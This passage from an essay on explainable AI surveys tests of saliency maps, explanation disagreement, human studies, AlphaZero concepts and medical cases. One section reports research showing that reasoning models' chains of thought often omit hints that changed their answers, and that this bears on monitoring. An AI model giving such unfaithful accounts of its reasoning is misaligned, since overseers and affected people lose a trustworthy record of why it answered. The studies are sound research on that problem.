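Song and colleagues then blurred the maps from a range of methods. Blurring can't add information about the network, since it uses only the map. Yet it improved the ROAR score in 76 of 81 comparisons, though some of the improvements were small. On ROAD, a later version of the test, it improved the score in 78 of 81. *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* (2021) had already raised the possibility that ROAR favors blurred maps, after smoothing its own maps brought them level with the best methods. Hooker and colleagues had noticed that VarGrad and SmoothGrad-Squared tend to remove whole objects, so the large gap in the table may partly reflect this bias.

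A more basic problem than blur is that ROAR measures how much the top-ranked inputs reveal about the label, while a network may rely on something else. Suppose each input is a pair of coin flips and the correct label is the first flip, but a badly trained network relies on the second. A faithful explanation ranks the second flip highest. Deleting that flip leaves the first, which still determines the label, so the explanation gets the worst possible score. A fixed rule that always ranks the first flip highest gets the best score, even though it doesn't depend on the network at all. Song and colleagues prove the general point with a similar example.

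The same thing can happen with a good network if two inputs carry the same information. If a lender's network relies on income, and spending rises and falls with income, a network retrained without income can use spending instead. Its accuracy hardly falls. Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until all the redundant inputs are gone.

One way to avoid retraining is to prepare the original network for missing inputs. Madsen and colleagues name three promising directions for the field, one of which is designing models so that the faithfulness of explanations is easy to measure. Steerling has this advantage because its training already included texts with hidden words. Julius Adebayo, who led the tests with random weights, later helped develop it.

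### Planting a misleading cue

In a more realistic test, researchers train a network to rely on a misleading cue and check whether explanations reveal it. Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) did this with two kinds of X-ray and photographs of dogs in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*. For a network that estimates a child's stage of development from a hand X-ray, they added a hospital tag, "MGH", to every training image from the youngest group, so the network could identify that group by the tag. Other networks learned to rely on a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

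To confirm that a network had learned the shortcut, they added the cue to images from other groups and counted how often its answer changed to the planted one. They called a network "spurious" if this happened more than 85% of the time, and "normal" if it happened less than 10% of the time for every cue.

The ideal map for a network that relies on the tag highlights only the tag. The table gives the similarity between this ideal and the actual maps for images with a tag. A score of 1 is a perfect match. By the paper's rule of thumb, 0.5 to 0.7 is moderate similarity and anything above 0.75 is high.

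| Task and network | Gradients | SmoothGrad | Integrated Gradients | Guided Backprop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hand X-rays, relies on the tag | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.67 | 0.81 |
| Hand X-rays, ignores the tag | 0.56 | 0.53 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Dog breeds, relies on the tag | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.88 |
| Dog breeds, ignores the tag | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.77 | 0.81 |

The first and third rows look encouraging, but the other two show that the maps also highlight the tag when the network ignores it. For dogs, plain gradients matched the ideal slightly better for the network that ignored the tag than for the one that relied on it. A bright tag would therefore give an engineer little reason to conclude that the network depended on it. None of the methods reliably revealed the blurred background, which has no distinct object to highlight.

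The engineer might also not know that tags are a problem and look only at images without them. Adebayo and colleagues simulated this by comparing the two networks' maps for clean images. If the maps are alike, they give no warning. For hand X-rays, the similarity was 0.75 with Guided Backprop but only 0.35 to 0.39 with the other three methods, which is weak by the rule of thumb. The maps from those three methods did differ, so the scores alone don't prove that the methods are useless here. But an engineer normally has only one network and nothing to compare it with, and a map of a clean image can't point to a tag that isn't there.

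The researchers also tested two other kinds of explanation. TCAV measures how much a network's output depends on a concept the user defines with examples. It detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, and did not falsely detect them in normal networks, but it missed the blur. The other method ranks training images by their influence on an answer. It ranked more images with the cue highly when the network relied on the cue, but only if the engineer had thought to start from an image that contained it.

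*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) disputes the general conclusion, arguing that some kinds of explanation may be effective at revealing an unknown cue. It proposes a score for comparing how well different kinds do this. But a statistical trace in a set of explanations helps only if somebody notices it and works out what caused it.

Nobody had tried to hide these cues, but people can build models whose explanations mislead. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (Popoola and Sheppard, 2026) cites work in which SHAP and LIME both failed to detect discrimination by such models.

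### When methods disagree

Without a known answer, people might compare several methods to see whether they agree, and so gain confidence in an explanation. For *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning* (2022), Krishna, Han and colleagues interviewed 25 data scientists who used such methods at work. Twenty-two said they almost always used more than one method on the same prediction, and 21 said they had often seen the results conflict. One recalled a loan refusal in which bankruptcy was a reason to refuse according to one method and a reason not to according to another.

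Krishna and colleagues then applied six methods to the same predictions: LIME, Kernel SHAP, plain gradients, gradients multiplied by the input, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients. They measured agreement in several ways. Feature agreement is the share of the top k features that two explanations have in common. Rank agreement also requires the shared features to have the same rank in both.

The COMPAS data have seven features, and agreement was measured on the top five. Feature agreement, the share of top features that two methods have in common, was fairly high, but two sets of five chosen from seven always share at least three, so even random explanations would score 0.6 or more. Correlations between the full rankings are more informative. For 10 of the 15 pairs of methods, the correlation was negative for some defendants, meaning that features near the top of one list tended to be near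 the bottom of the other.

For a network that sorts news articles by topic, fewer than 10% of the top 11 words were in the same position in two explanations in most cases. For images, agreement depended on the size of the parts being scored. LIME and Kernel SHAP, which score patches of an image, had a rank correlation of 0.90. SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients, which score single pixels, had a correlation of 0.001, about what two random orderings would give.

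Methods can disagree without any of them being wrong, as the rectangle showed, even on a transparent model. Suppose a score is 3 times the first input plus the second, and the inputs are 1 and 10. The gradients are 3 and 1, so the first input ranks higher. Multiplying them by the input values gives 3 and 10, which reverses the ranking. Both rankings are correct, because the gradients measure how much the score changes per unit of each input, while the products measure how much each input adds to the score. Krishna and colleagues found that methods also disagreed on logistic regression, although the disagreement was often stronger for neural networks.

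This defence works only for users who know which question they are asking. In a second study, Krishna and colleagues showed 25 people pairs of conflicting explanations and asked which they would rely on. In 86% of responses, participants either used an arbitrary rule, such as picking a favourite method, or didn't know how to decide. Such people could try methods until one gives the answer they prefer.

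*Reckoning with the Disagreement Problem* (2023) proposes training networks so that explanation methods agree more often. This would make the results less confusing, but two methods can agree and both be wrong. The approach also requires changing how the network is trained.

### Language models' accounts of their own reasoning

Many language models now write out reasons in a long text, called a chain of thought, before they answer. The model uses this text as input for what it writes next, so the text can affect the answer, and readers may take it for a record of how the model reached that answer. But Madsen and colleagues, Steerling's developers, warn that the text may give a plausible reason unrelated to the computation that produced the answer.

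Miles Turpin and colleagues tested models' explanations in 2023 by adding misleading hints to questions, such as a remark that the user thinks a certain wrong answer is right. The hints reduced GPT-3.5's accuracy by as much as 36 percentage points. The team read 426 explanations supporting answers that the hints had pushed a model towards, and only one mentioned the hint.

In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), researchers at Anthropic repeated the experiment with models trained to reason at length. They asked each multiple-choice question with and without a hint. Some hints were opinions from the user, while others were answers hidden in the question's formatting or in attached code. The researchers kept the cases where the model switched to the hinted answer, then checked whether its chain of thought mentioned using the hint. They also corrected for switches that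 could have happened by chance.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases on average, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. When the hint said that somebody had obtained the answer through unauthorised access, Claude mentioned it in 41% of cases and R1 in 19%. Claude's chains of thought were longer when they left out the hint, averaging about 2,060 tokens against 1,440, so lack of space was not the reason for the omissions. Both models date from early 2025, and newer ones may differ.

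The Anthropic researchers also trained a model further on difficult tasks, rewarding it only for correct answers. This training made the model mention hints more often at first, but the rate levelled off at 28% on one set of questions and 20% on a harder set.

In 60% to 75% of these cases, the chain of thought left out a hint that the researchers knew had changed the answer. Such a text can still contain correct reasoning, so these rates don't measure how much of a chain of thought is false. But a reader who saw only the text would have believed that the model chose its answer for other reasons. Someone who wants to know whether, say, an applicant's name influenced a model would be in the same position.

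METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, objected in August 2025 that a model can use such simple hints without writing anything down. When its researchers made the hints complicated enough that models had to work through them, the chains of thought almost always showed that work. A chain of thought is therefore much better evidence about long calculations than about small influences. This helps someone watching for an elaborate plan, but it doesn't help the applicant.

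### Choosing a method for a definite question

Defenders of post-hoc explanation can reply that many of these tests are too demanding for a general-purpose method. Some methods did well when the researchers had a definite question. TCAV could distinguish networks that used the tag from networks that didn't, and in an experiment with 200 people, it was the only method that led participants who knew about possible cues to reject a faulty model. Adebayo and colleagues therefore advise engineers who suspect a visible cue to compute explanations on images that contain it, for the class that the cue would favour.

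The best result for a definite question came from the check that Adebayo and colleagues used to set up their experiment. They added a cue to the images and counted how many of each network's answers changed. This identified the networks that relied on blur, a cue that every explanation method had trouble detecting. The theorem of Bilodeau and colleagues does not apply to this kind of direct test, which needs no saliency map.

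But someone has to suspect blur before testing for it, and explanations were attractive partly because they might reveal biases nobody had suspected. If explanations work reliably only when the user already knows what to look for, they lose much of this advantage over measuring the bias directly.

Post-hoc explanations can still be useful. LIME revealed that a classifier of messages about religion relied on words like "Posting", which its users may not have suspected. This flaw was easy to recognise because the words appeared in the messages being explained and anyone could see that they were irrelevant. An engineer could then confirm the finding by deleting "Posting" from a few hundred messages and counting how many of the classifier's answers changed.

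## Experiments with people

Even a faithful explanation may not help its readers, and experiments with people are needed to find out whether it does. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) ran four such experiments with 3,800 participants in total. Their model was far simpler than a neural network, which helps to show how little complexity it takes before people have trouble following a model.

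### Two inputs or eight

The participants estimated the prices of apartments on New York's Upper West Side with help from a linear model. Everyone saw the same eight facts about each apartment, such as its size and its distance from the subway. Some people had a model that used two of these facts, and others had one that used all eight. Half of each group saw the model's weights, while the other half saw only its predictions. The two-input model was

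price = $350,000 × bathrooms + $1,000 × square feet − $260,000

so an apartment with one bathroom and 925 square feet comes to $1,015,000. The eight-input model kept these weights and added six more. Both models explained 82% of the variation in prices, and for ordinary apartments the researchers picked cases where the two rounded predictions agreed. Any difference in behaviour therefore came from how the model looked on the screen.

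In the first experiment, 1,250 people practised on ten apartments and saw the actual prices. Most of them then guessed what the model would predict for each of 12 new apartments, saw its prediction and estimated the price themselves. About a fifth had no model and only estimated prices.

People who saw two weights were the best at guessing the model's output, and people who saw eight were the worst, behind even those who saw none. The eight-weight model is still transparent by Lipton's strict standard, simulatability, because calculating its output takes only eight multiplications and a little addition. Anyone could do this with a pencil in a few minutes, but people going through a dozen apartments apparently didn't. In this setting, people stopped understanding the model somewhere between two inputs and eight, long before the arithmetic became impossible. The researchers hadn't planned this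 particular comparison, though their second experiment gave the same result. They also point out that the larger model had a confusing negative weight for the total number of rooms.

The ten or so weights in a typical LIME explanation may therefore do little to help people predict what a model will do next. Spotting an absurd word in the explanation, such as "Posting" in the messages about religion, is much easier.

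The model's predictions were better than people's own, so participants would have been more accurate if they had copied them. Seeing the model's two weights made no significant difference to how closely participants followed its predictions, compared with using a hidden model that had eight inputs. In the first experiment, however, they reported slightly more confidence in the visible model, by a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

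The most surprising result came from a test apartment with one bedroom, three bathrooms and 726 square feet. The model valued it at about $1.5 million because it adds $350,000 for every bathroom, however few bedrooms there are. The researchers invented the apartment, so it has no true price, but people who priced it without a model gave much lower estimates. Those who could see the model's weights stayed closer to the inflated price than those who couldn't, even though the weights showed the cause of the error.

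A second experiment with 750 new people and prices divided by ten gave the same results. In the third, 1,000 people wrote down their own estimates before they met the model. This allowed the researchers to calculate the weight of advice:

|final estimate − first estimate| / |model's prediction − first estimate|

Someone who starts at $800,000, sees a prediction of $1.2 million and settles on $1 million has given the prediction a weight of 0.5. Again, the visible two-input model and the hidden eight-input model influenced people about equally. But people who saw the model's weights were no longer worse at correcting mistakes, perhaps because they had already looked carefully at each apartment.

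The fourth experiment, with 800 people, tested this idea. Half of them got a message that the apartment had an unusual combination of bedrooms and bathrooms. The message moved their estimates further from the model's price, and showing them the weights no longer made a difference. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues suspect that information overload is the cause, because people busy with the numbers overlook how unusual the apartment is.

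This suggests that transparent models don't automatically protect users from errors, but transparency is still useful. The researchers found their trick apartments by reading the weights and noticing how much a bathroom added to the price, which would have taken much more work with a black box. The same few numbers helped people who had time to look for a weakness but distracted people who just wanted a price.

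### What people think they understand

Asking people whether an explanation is clear is a poor way to find out what they learned from it. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) asked 400 French adults to imagine that a bank's algorithm had refused them a loan. A quarter got no explanation, and another quarter saw the scorecard that had made the decision. The rest were told that a small neural network had decided, and saw either Shapley values or a counterfactual explanation for the amount and length of the loan. The scorecard and the network were about equally accurate on the underlying German credit data.

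People rated their own understanding from 1 to 7. They then answered two factual questions on each of three topics, so the test scores run from 0 to 2.

| | No explanation | Scorecard | Shapley values | Counterfactual |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I understand the algorithm" (rating) | 4.06 | 4.90 | 4.45 | 3.98 |
| Which facts counted for or against me? (test) | 1.06 | 1.36 | 1.52 | 1.16 |
| "I could change my application to get the loan" (rating) | 3.97 | 4.84 | 4.46 | 4.86 |
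| Which change would help? (test) | 0.49 | 1.36 | 0.55 | 1.05 |
| "I could predict other decisions" (rating) | 3.93 | 5.02 | 4.31 | 4.36 |
| What would happen with other facts? (test) | 0.78 | 1.22 | 0.80 | 0.56 |

Shapley values gave people the best idea of which facts had counted against them. They also made people feel able to improve their applications, but on the test these people did hardly better than those given no explanation. Bilodeau and colleagues warn about this mistake with their theorem. People given the counterfactual also felt better able to predict other decisions, but they were worse at it than people given no explanation.

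These results are partly due to what each explanation contains. The counterfactual covered only the amount and length of the loan, while the last test asked about property and past loans. One right answer was also that asking for a larger loan improved the applicant's chances, which goes against common sense and probably explains why people without an explanation scored only 0.49. So the low scores aren't evidence that Shapley values are hard to read. But they do show that people can become more confident without becoming more able, and a bank couldn't detect this by surveying its customers, because the survey would measure only their confidence.

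Experts' preferences aren't a much safer guide. *The future of human-centric eXplainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) is not post-hoc explanations* (Swamy, Frej and Käser, 2023) reports that people in several studies found explanations helpful but disagreed about which method was most trustworthy, and mostly preferred explanations that matched what they already believed. In Swamy's thesis, *A Human-Centric Approach to Explainable AI for Personalized Education* (2025), educators who judged explanations of students' predicted results thought they could act on them but disagreed about which ones to trust.

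### Do explanations improve decisions?

Another approach is to count correct decisions rather than measure understanding. Haag (2026), in *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance*, combined 33 studies of tasks with right and wrong answers. Haag measured effects with Hedges' g, the difference between two groups' average scores divided by the typical spread of individual scores.

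People who had an AI's prediction and an explanation did clearly better than people with no help (g = 0.52), but only slightly better than people who had the prediction alone (g = 0.09, 95% interval 0.01 to 0.16). Nearly all the benefit therefore seems to come from the prediction. If individual scores typically varied by 10 percentage points, the two differences would be about five points and one point.

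Even the one point may be an overestimate. The effect of adding an explanation was 0.05 in the studies with the lowest risk of bias, which chance could easily produce, and 0.28 in those with the highest risk. Haag found no significant difference between feature attributions, counterfactuals and examples.

Explanations can help in some cases even when their average effect is near zero. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (2025) reanalyses two earlier studies and finds that explanations improved decisions when they contained information people lacked. All three explanations it examined helped people detect deceptive texts, a task they were bad at, but did little to help them judge whether a text was positive or negative, which they could already do. Detecting deception is hard without help. In one dataset in *Beyond AI advice* (2026), unaided people recognised fake hotel reviews 51.1% of the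 time, barely better than chance.

Senoner, Schallmoser and colleagues (2024), in *Explainable AI improves task performance in human–AI collaboration*, report that domain experts performed better on visual inspection tasks when given heatmaps. A heatmap shows an inspector where to look, and the inspector can then check the spot directly. This may be why heatmaps help even if they poorly represent what the network computed.

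There may also be better ways to use the AI's prediction than explaining it. *Beyond AI advice* compares 16 kinds of explained advice with a procedure that combines independent judgements from people and the AI. The procedure was more accurate in 11 of the 16 comparisons. It did worse on the hotel reviews, where people's own judgements added little.

### When a good explanation supports a wrong answer

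A person relies too much on an AI if they accept wrong outputs or let it make decisions it shouldn't. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) gives the example of a doctor who accepts an AI's diagnosis without checking it against the patient's symptoms. Explanations are supposed to prevent this by showing when the AI's reasons are bad, but they can increase overreliance if people take the existence of reasons as evidence that the answer is right. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* cites an experiment in which people treated explanations as a general sign of competence and didn't weigh the content of each one.

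People can distinguish between right and wrong AI advice to some extent. In *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025), participants made a choice, saw the AI's suggestion and could then switch. They switched 48% of the time when the AI was right and 34% of the time when it was wrong.

*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (2026) studies answers from language models, and defines false trust as

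(wrong answers that people judged correct) / (all answers that people judged correct)

Participants accepted more answers when they also saw the model's written reasoning or an explanation composed afterwards. False trust, the share of accepted answers that were wrong, was very high when explanations argued only for the answer and lowest when they gave points for and against it. A language model can easily write a one-sided case whether or not the answer is right, so its fluency is very weak evidence that the answer is right.

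Making the text more persuasive doesn't help either. In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026), 24 of the 80 people who saw only the AI's predictions were more accurate than the AI. The share was similar with neutral explanations and lower with two kinds written to different levels of persuasiveness. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), an explanation did not help people recover from bad advice. When the AI's prediction was wrong, their accuracy was 33.67% both before and after they saw the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy went from 64.81% to 62.04%. These results are too uncertain to rule out a moderate effect in either direction.

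More specific explanations look more promising. *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026) found that explanations pointing to evidence in the question increased appropriate switching by 12%. Readers can check a quoted clue, unlike a general assurance that the model considered everything. The paper also cites earlier evidence that people rely less on wrong answers if they have to engage with the problem before deciding. The third apartment experiment fits this, since participants had to commit to their own price first.

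Over-reliance also makes people's accuracy an unreliable measure of an explanation's quality. Suppose people alone are right 60% of the time and an AI is right 80% of the time. An explanation that contained no information about the model but persuaded everyone to copy the AI would raise their accuracy by 20 points. It would look like a success in an experiment, even though people would catch none of the AI's errors.

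### Teaching AlphaZero's ideas to grandmasters

Most of these experiments give people an explanation and test them immediately afterward. Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, tried teaching people instead. The researchers worked with AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing against itself and became far stronger than any human. AlphaZero combines a neural network, which rates positions and suggests moves, with a search through possible continuations.

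The researchers looked for concepts, which they represented as directions in the network's internal values:

1. Collect positions where two versions of AlphaZero, one 75 Elo points stronger than the other, prefer different moves. These positions are likely to involve something that AlphaZero learned late.
2. In each position, compare the continuation that the search chose with some that it rejected.
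3. Find a list of weights v that gives the chosen continuation at least as high a score as the rejected ones at every step. (For plans that avoid something, the inequality is reversed.)
4. Check that the concept can be taught. Train a weaker version of AlphaZero on positions that illustrate it, then see whether it picks the full version's moves in new ones.
5. Check that the concept is new, by testing whether patterns from AlphaZero's games reproduce v better than patterns from human games.

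In symbols, the third step is

minimise ‖v‖₁ subject to v·z⁺ ≥ v·z⁻

where z⁺ and z⁻ are the network's internal values along the chosen and rejected continuations. Minimising ‖v‖₁, the sum of the weights' sizes, keeps most weights at zero. The fourth step eliminated 97.6% of the candidates and the fifth another 27.1% of the remainder, so fewer than two in a hundred survived.

Four grandmasters took part: Vladimir Kramnik, Dommaraju Gukesh, Hou Yifan and Maxime Vachier-Lagrave. Each first tried to find the best move in four positions for each of three or four concepts. They then studied AlphaZero's preferred continuations for the same positions, and finally tackled new positions that illustrated the same concepts. A move counted as correct if it was AlphaZero's. The percentages in the paper correspond to these numbers of positions:

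| Grandmaster | Correct before | Correct after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 (0%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 2 | 4 of 12 (33%) | 7 of 12 (58%) |
| 3 | 3 of 12 (25%) | 5 of 12 (42%) |
| 4 | 6 of 16 (38%) | 7 of 16 (44%) |

All four grandmasters improved, together going from 13 correct moves out of 52 to 24 out of 52. In one concept, AlphaZero improves its own pieces while restricting the opponent's, for instance by provoking a pawn move that later leaves the king exposed. The grandmaster who studied this concept found none of four moves beforehand and two of four afterwards. Another concept, playing for space when behind in material, didn't transfer. A grandmaster found AlphaZero's move in one of the early positions but missed it in a later one.

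The numbers are small, and the fourth player improved by only one position. There was also no comparison group of grandmasters who solved both sets without seeing AlphaZero's continuations, so practice or an easier second set could account for some of the improvement. The team did make such a comparison for the weaker version of AlphaZero, which learned a concept much better from positions that illustrated it than from random ones. This is the best evidence that the concepts were real, although the student was a neural network rather than a person.

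### How far teaching can move the limit

If the grandmasters did learn something, then whether something is too complicated for people to follow depends partly on which people, and on what they have had a chance to study. The grandmasters were given a dozen or so worked examples but no rule, and they filled in the rest from decades of chess. The same positions would mean almost nothing to a beginner. Suzuki and Wang's inequality allows for this, because a faithful explanation can be shorter if the reader already knows a lot.

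The apartment study also contains a small sign that people can learn from a model. In a pilot, people who had seen the two-weight model began to make estimates close to its predictions before seeing them, apparently because they had picked up the formula from earlier examples. The researchers treated this as a nuisance and changed the design to avoid it.

Feedback may matter as much as the explanation. In *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, Berger, Burton and colleagues (2025) reanalysed 74 studies of people working with AI. They compared each team with whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. Teams given explanations but no feedback on the right answers did worse than the better partner alone (g = −0.31). Teams given both tended to do better (g = 0.30), though the interval, −0.18 to 0.48, includes zero. These results are compatible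 with Haag's small positive effect, which comes from comparing people given advice with an explanation to people given advice without one.

None of the 74 studies randomly assigned which participants got feedback, so something else about the studies could explain the difference. But it makes sense that feedback would help, because someone who never learns which answers were wrong can't discover which explanations tend to accompany wrong answers.

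Teaching has so far only slightly increased how much people understand of these programs. After the lessons, some of the world's best players still chose a different move from AlphaZero in more than half of the test positions, and those positions covered only a few concepts, which the researchers had selected because they could be taught. Knowing some of a program's ideas is useful to a chess player, but it is much less than understanding how the program gets from a position to a move.

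The wider research provides even less evidence about the effects of long experience. According to Berger and colleagues, the typical study had one session, 30 decisions, no practice and no feedback. All the apartment buyers were American online workers on small fixed payments, and the rejected borrowers had only imagined needing the money. Experiments that last less than an hour can't show whether a loan officer who uses one system every day for years would learn where its explanations go wrong or would stop reading them.

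## Cases from medicine, science and credit

Doctors often rely on treatments that nobody can explain. They prescribed aspirin for about 70 years before anyone worked out how it relieves pain. So even in medicine, where mistakes can kill, it is not obvious that people need reasons for a network's outputs, as step 3 claims.

### Pneumonia and asthma

In the mid-1990s, a large research project compared methods for predicting which pneumonia patients would die, so that hospitals could admit high-risk patients and treat the others as outpatients. *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015) reports that neural networks were the most accurate. On one dataset, their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression. On a second, the networks led by about 0.02. The AUC is the chance that a model gives a higher risk to a random patient who died than to a random survivor,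 so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect model scores 1.

The project also tried a program that learns if-then rules. It was less accurate, but people could read its rules, and one of them was that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia. The pattern was real because hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, which worked so well that they died less often than other patients. But a hospital that used the pattern to decide whom to send home would have turned away people who badly needed treatment.

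The researchers assumed that the networks had learned this pattern too, since the networks were trained on similar records, but nobody found it inside them. The researchers knew several ways to correct a network for asthma, but they worried about similar unknown patterns. Pregnant women, for example, might also get more intensive care, and a network could learn that pregnancy lowers risk. The researchers therefore chose logistic regression. It too had learned that asthma lowers risk, but anyone could see the weight it gave to asthma and change it.

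Two decades later, Caruana and colleagues returned to the second dataset, which covers 14,199 patients, with an additive model that included some pairs of variables. Its AUC was 0.858, against 0.843 for logistic regression and 0.846 for a random forest. The model learned the asthma pattern again, and its graphs showed the pattern plainly. They also showed chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowering the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. The original project had not noticed these two patterns. *GAM Changer* (2021) describes another oddity in these data, a 4.89% rise in the predicted risk of death between the ages of 86 and 87. Two black-box models share the odd age pattern, but it is harder to spot in them.

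The case is good evidence for step 3. A network that learned the asthma pattern would have scored better on an ordinary accuracy test, because the patients with asthma in the test data had also gone to intensive care. The case is not evidence for step 4, since nobody explained the network and the warning came from a different model that people could read. On the second dataset, the case counts against step 2, because a readable model later closed most of the gap with the network. On the first dataset, the project accepted a large loss of 0.09 in AUC for safety.

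LIME and SHAP didn't exist yet, as a defender of proxies can point out. I think SHAP values for a network with a few dozen named inputs would probably have shown asthma lowering the predicted risk, and that a doctor would have seen at once that something was wrong. But the researchers were mainly worried about patterns that a doctor might not recognise as wrong.

### Explanations at the bedside

Post-hoc methods now dominate clinical AI, according to *Research integrity and data ethics in AI-driven integrated healthcare* (2026). In a 2021 article in *The Lancet Digital Health*, Marzyeh Ghassemi, Luke Oakden-Rayner and Andrew Beam objected to relying on these methods and called explainable AI a "false hope" for decisions about individual patients. According to Oh, they worry that doctors will read too much into unreliable explanations and see in them what they already believe.

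A heatmap that highlights a white patch in the lower left lung can make a doctor more confident in a diagnosis of pneumonia without adding evidence for it, since the network may have responded to the edge of the heart instead.

Oh replies that human experts also suffer from confirmation bias, and nobody concludes that we should ignore their explanations. That is fair, but it only shows that proxies may be no worse than a colleague's reasons. Unlike a heatmap, a colleague can also answer a follow-up question or admit to guessing.

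Despite this objection, the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Trust and accuracy*, a report on a talk by Ghassemi, recommends using explanations to audit and monitor systems. An auditor who looks at thousands of heatmaps can notice that many highlight a hospital tag and then test whether the model relies on it, which a doctor looking at one patient's heatmap can't do.

The US Food and Drug Administration has cleared many medical devices that use black-box models. *Beware explanations from AI in health care* (2021) cautions regulators against requiring explanations for such devices, since at present those explanations would have to be post-hoc.

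### Whether testing can replace explanation

If explanations can mislead doctors, hospitals might do better to test a system thoroughly and leave it unexplained. Norvig's suggestion to judge a system by its outputs over time supports this approach. *To explain or not to explain?* (2022) reports a similar argument that clinicians may care more about whether a source is trustworthy than about how it reached its answer, provided that somebody has validated the source.

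The philosopher Juan Durán sets out a more careful version, called computational reliabilism, in *Beyond transparency* (Durán, 2025). On this view, a person is justified in believing an algorithm's output if the algorithm is reliable, meaning that it tends to give true outputs. No one has to trace how it produced the output. People trust a microscope in much the same way, because its makers applied the laws of optics, its users know how to handle it, and other scientists can check what they see.

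Durán does not think a high test score is enough to make a network reliable. In 2016, Xiaolin Wu and Xi Zhang trained a network to sort more than 1,850 identity photographs into "criminal" and "non-criminal", and it reached an AUC of 0.954. They checked for overfitting by retraining it with random labels, and its accuracy fell to 48%, about what guessing would give. The network did well by the usual technical standards, but Durán considers it unreliable because nothing known about crime justifies inferring criminality from a face. Listing the facial features the network used wouldn't help, since this would only describe how it produced the answer.

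Durán therefore looks for several kinds of "reliability indicator". Some are technical, such as performance measures. Others come from scientific practice, such as whether the algorithm fits established theory and how experts judge it. A third kind comes from how a research community accepts or rejects results. This is a much higher standard than Norvig's, and most drugs would meet something like it. *Machine Learning and Knowledge* (2023) notes that the comparison with instruments is imperfect, because engineers understand the computations in most instruments but not those in a trained network.

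The medical and criminal examples test Durán's view differently. People could see the problem with the face network without looking inside it, because its only input was a face. The pneumonia networks had dozens of sensible inputs, including asthma, which does matter to the outcome. An expert who approved the list of inputs and the test scores could easily have approved the network. The mistake was in the direction of asthma's effect, and an expert had to see that direction, or think of testing it, to object.

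### What tests leave out

A test can only reveal mistakes on the cases it contains. *Reliability, Faithfulness, and the Limits of Post-hoc Explanations of Opaque Scientific Models* (Oh and Jin, 2026) illustrates this with a 2021 study by DeGrave and colleagues of networks that detected COVID-19 in chest X-rays. The networks did well on held-out images from the same sources but lost about half their performance at new hospitals. Saliency maps showed that they relied partly on the markers that label the left and right sides of an X-ray. To confirm this, the team swapped markers between positive and negative images, which changed the output far more than swapping random patches of the same size. The positive and negative images had come from different places, so the markers predicted the diagnosis.

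Tests at other hospitals exposed the problem without an explanation of the network, which counts in favor of testing. But Oh and Jin describe a second kind of shortcut that such tests can't expose. Suppose sick patients lie differently on the table from healthy ones at every hospital that anyone can test. A network that detects posture would then give the same predictions on all the available images as one that detects disease, so their test results would be the same. Adding more hospitals wouldn't help as long as the pattern holds there too.

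A single patient who was sick but positioned like a healthy person would be enough to distinguish the two networks. To get such a case, someone would first have to suspect that posture mattered, then either create the case, perhaps by editing an image, or find a ward that positions everybody the same way.

If every hospital sends patients with asthma to intensive care, records from more hospitals will only confirm that these patients rarely die. Revealing the network's error of treating asthma as a sign of low risk would take cases of patients with asthma who got ordinary care, and doctors can't ethically withhold treatment to produce them. A clinical trial of the network would eventually have revealed the error, because the network's advice would have changed who got intensive care. But that would have harmed patients, so the project kept the networks out of the trial.

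So testing can replace explanation where mistakes do little harm, outcomes arrive quickly and the system's use doesn't change what happens to the people in the data. Weather forecasting nearly meets these conditions. Deciding who gets a hospital bed is far from meeting them, but even in that case an explanation helps only if somebody knows enough to object to it. The saliency maps highlighted the side markers just as they did cloudy areas of lung, and it took knowledge of radiology to see that only the cloudy areas were a clue to disease.

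### Fat cells in the pancreas

Oh's defence of proxies in science relies on *Explainable AI-based analysis of human pancreas sections* (Klein, Ziegler and colleagues, 2026), which examines how type 2 diabetes changes the pancreas. The changes are so subtle that pathologists can't reliably tell from a tissue sample whether the donor had the disease.

The team collected samples from 100 living people who had undergone pancreatic surgery, 35 of them with diabetes. They stained the tissue to mark different structures, including nerve fibres, blood vessels, fat cells and the hormone-producing cells in the islets, the clusters that make insulin. Then they proceeded in four stages:

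1. Train networks on images from 75 donors to predict who had diabetes, and test them on the other 25. The best combination reached an AUC of 0.956.
2. Use attention and attribution maps to find the regions that mattered most to the networks.
3. Turn the recurring regions into things one can measure, such as the size of fat-cell clusters or the distance from each islet to the nearest fat cell.
4. Check statistically whether these measurements are associated with diabetes, allowing for age, sex, body mass index and other diseases of the pancreas.

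In the single-stain images, donors with diabetes had more connective tissue, larger clusters of fat cells, and islets closer to fat. When islets were one standard deviation farther from fat, the odds of diabetes were roughly half as high. Klein and colleagues suggest that substances released by the fat cells may impair the islets.

The study suits Oh's defence of simplification because its fourth stage measured the tissue rather than the network. However, the statistical check was not an independent confirmation, because it used the same 100 donors whose images had suggested the measurements. It also treated six images per donor as separate observations, 600 in all, which probably makes the results look more certain than they are. With a second imaging technique, which gave one set of measurements per donor, none of the tissue measurements was significantly associated with diabetes, although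 the size and number of islets were associated with insulin secretion.

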